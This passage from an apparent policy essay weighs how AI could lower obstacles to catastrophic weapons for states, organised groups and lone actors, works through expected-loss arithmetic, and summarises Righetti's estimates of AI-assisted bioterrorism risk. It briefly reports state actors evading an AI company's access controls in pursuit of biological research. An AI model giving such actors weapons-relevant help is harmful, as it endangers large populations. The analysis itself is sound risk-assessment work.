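
| | Main obstacles so far | What AI might reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Cost, poor management, inspections | Need for scarce specialists | Plants for nuclear material, fear of retaliation |
| Organised groups | Lack of expertise, secrecy, police | Number of members and experts | Materials, premises, risk of arrest |
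| Lone actors | Lack of skill, time and helpers | Lack of skill and helpers | Access to materials and equipment, patience |

States already have laboratories, money and legal protection, so they could use better advice soonest. They are also the hardest users to exclude. Anthropic linked the biological research it disrupted in 2026 to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls" (quoted by Bettelheim and Owens). The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that a military institution was involved, though nobody outside the institution knows whether it intended to make a weapon.

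A state's decision to build or use catastrophic weapons depends less on how easy that is than on what the state expects to gain. Bostrom treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability, in which technology gives powerful actors an incentive to cause destruction, for example by letting whoever strikes first escape retaliation. The history of weapons' cost and complexity does not rule this out, because states have repeatedly paid for weapons they wanted that were very difficult to build.

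Specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology thought the main danger was that AI would help less-skilled groups and states, while most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled ones. Both could be right, because AI's help would make a skilled team's next attempt more likely to succeed and would also increase the number of attempts by unskilled actors.

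### When a small probability matters

Suppose an attack that would kill two million people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 0.001 × 2,000,000, or 2,000 deaths a year. If ten smaller attacks happen each year and each kills 20 people, they cause 200 deaths a year. The rare attack's expected loss is ten times as large, even though there is a 95% chance that it will not happen in the next 50 years. If AI doubled the rare attack's probability to 0.2%, the attack would still be very unlikely in any given year, but its expected loss would rise to 4,000 deaths a year.

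All of these numbers are invented, and others give very different answers.

| Chance each year | If 10,000 people would die | If 2 million would die | If 20 million would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 expected deaths a year | 20 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Doubling the risk would add one expected death every ten years in the top left corner, which would not justify much expense, and 200,000 a year in the bottom right. So anyone arguing that a precaution is worthwhile has to give reasons for the probability of the loss and for how far the precaution would reduce it, as well as showing that the possible loss is large.

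In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic started by a lone actor or a very small group. He puts the current risk at 0.15% a year and estimates that it would rise to 1.0% if future AI gave science graduates much more practical and planning help. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase he values at about $100 billion. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their estimates had the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

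Righetti's 90% range for the higher-risk case runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, and the estimates rest on judgement because no attack of this kind has happened. The central figures are medians. The long upper tail makes the average higher than the median, roughly four times as high if the distribution is close to lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Somebody who wants to minimise expected deaths should use the average, so much of the case for precautions depends on the outcomes that Righetti considers least likely.

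His estimates leave out states and larger groups, and they assume that nobody adds further safeguards. The increase from 2,000 to 14,000 is therefore closer to an estimate of how many deaths good safeguards might prevent than to a prediction of how many people will die.
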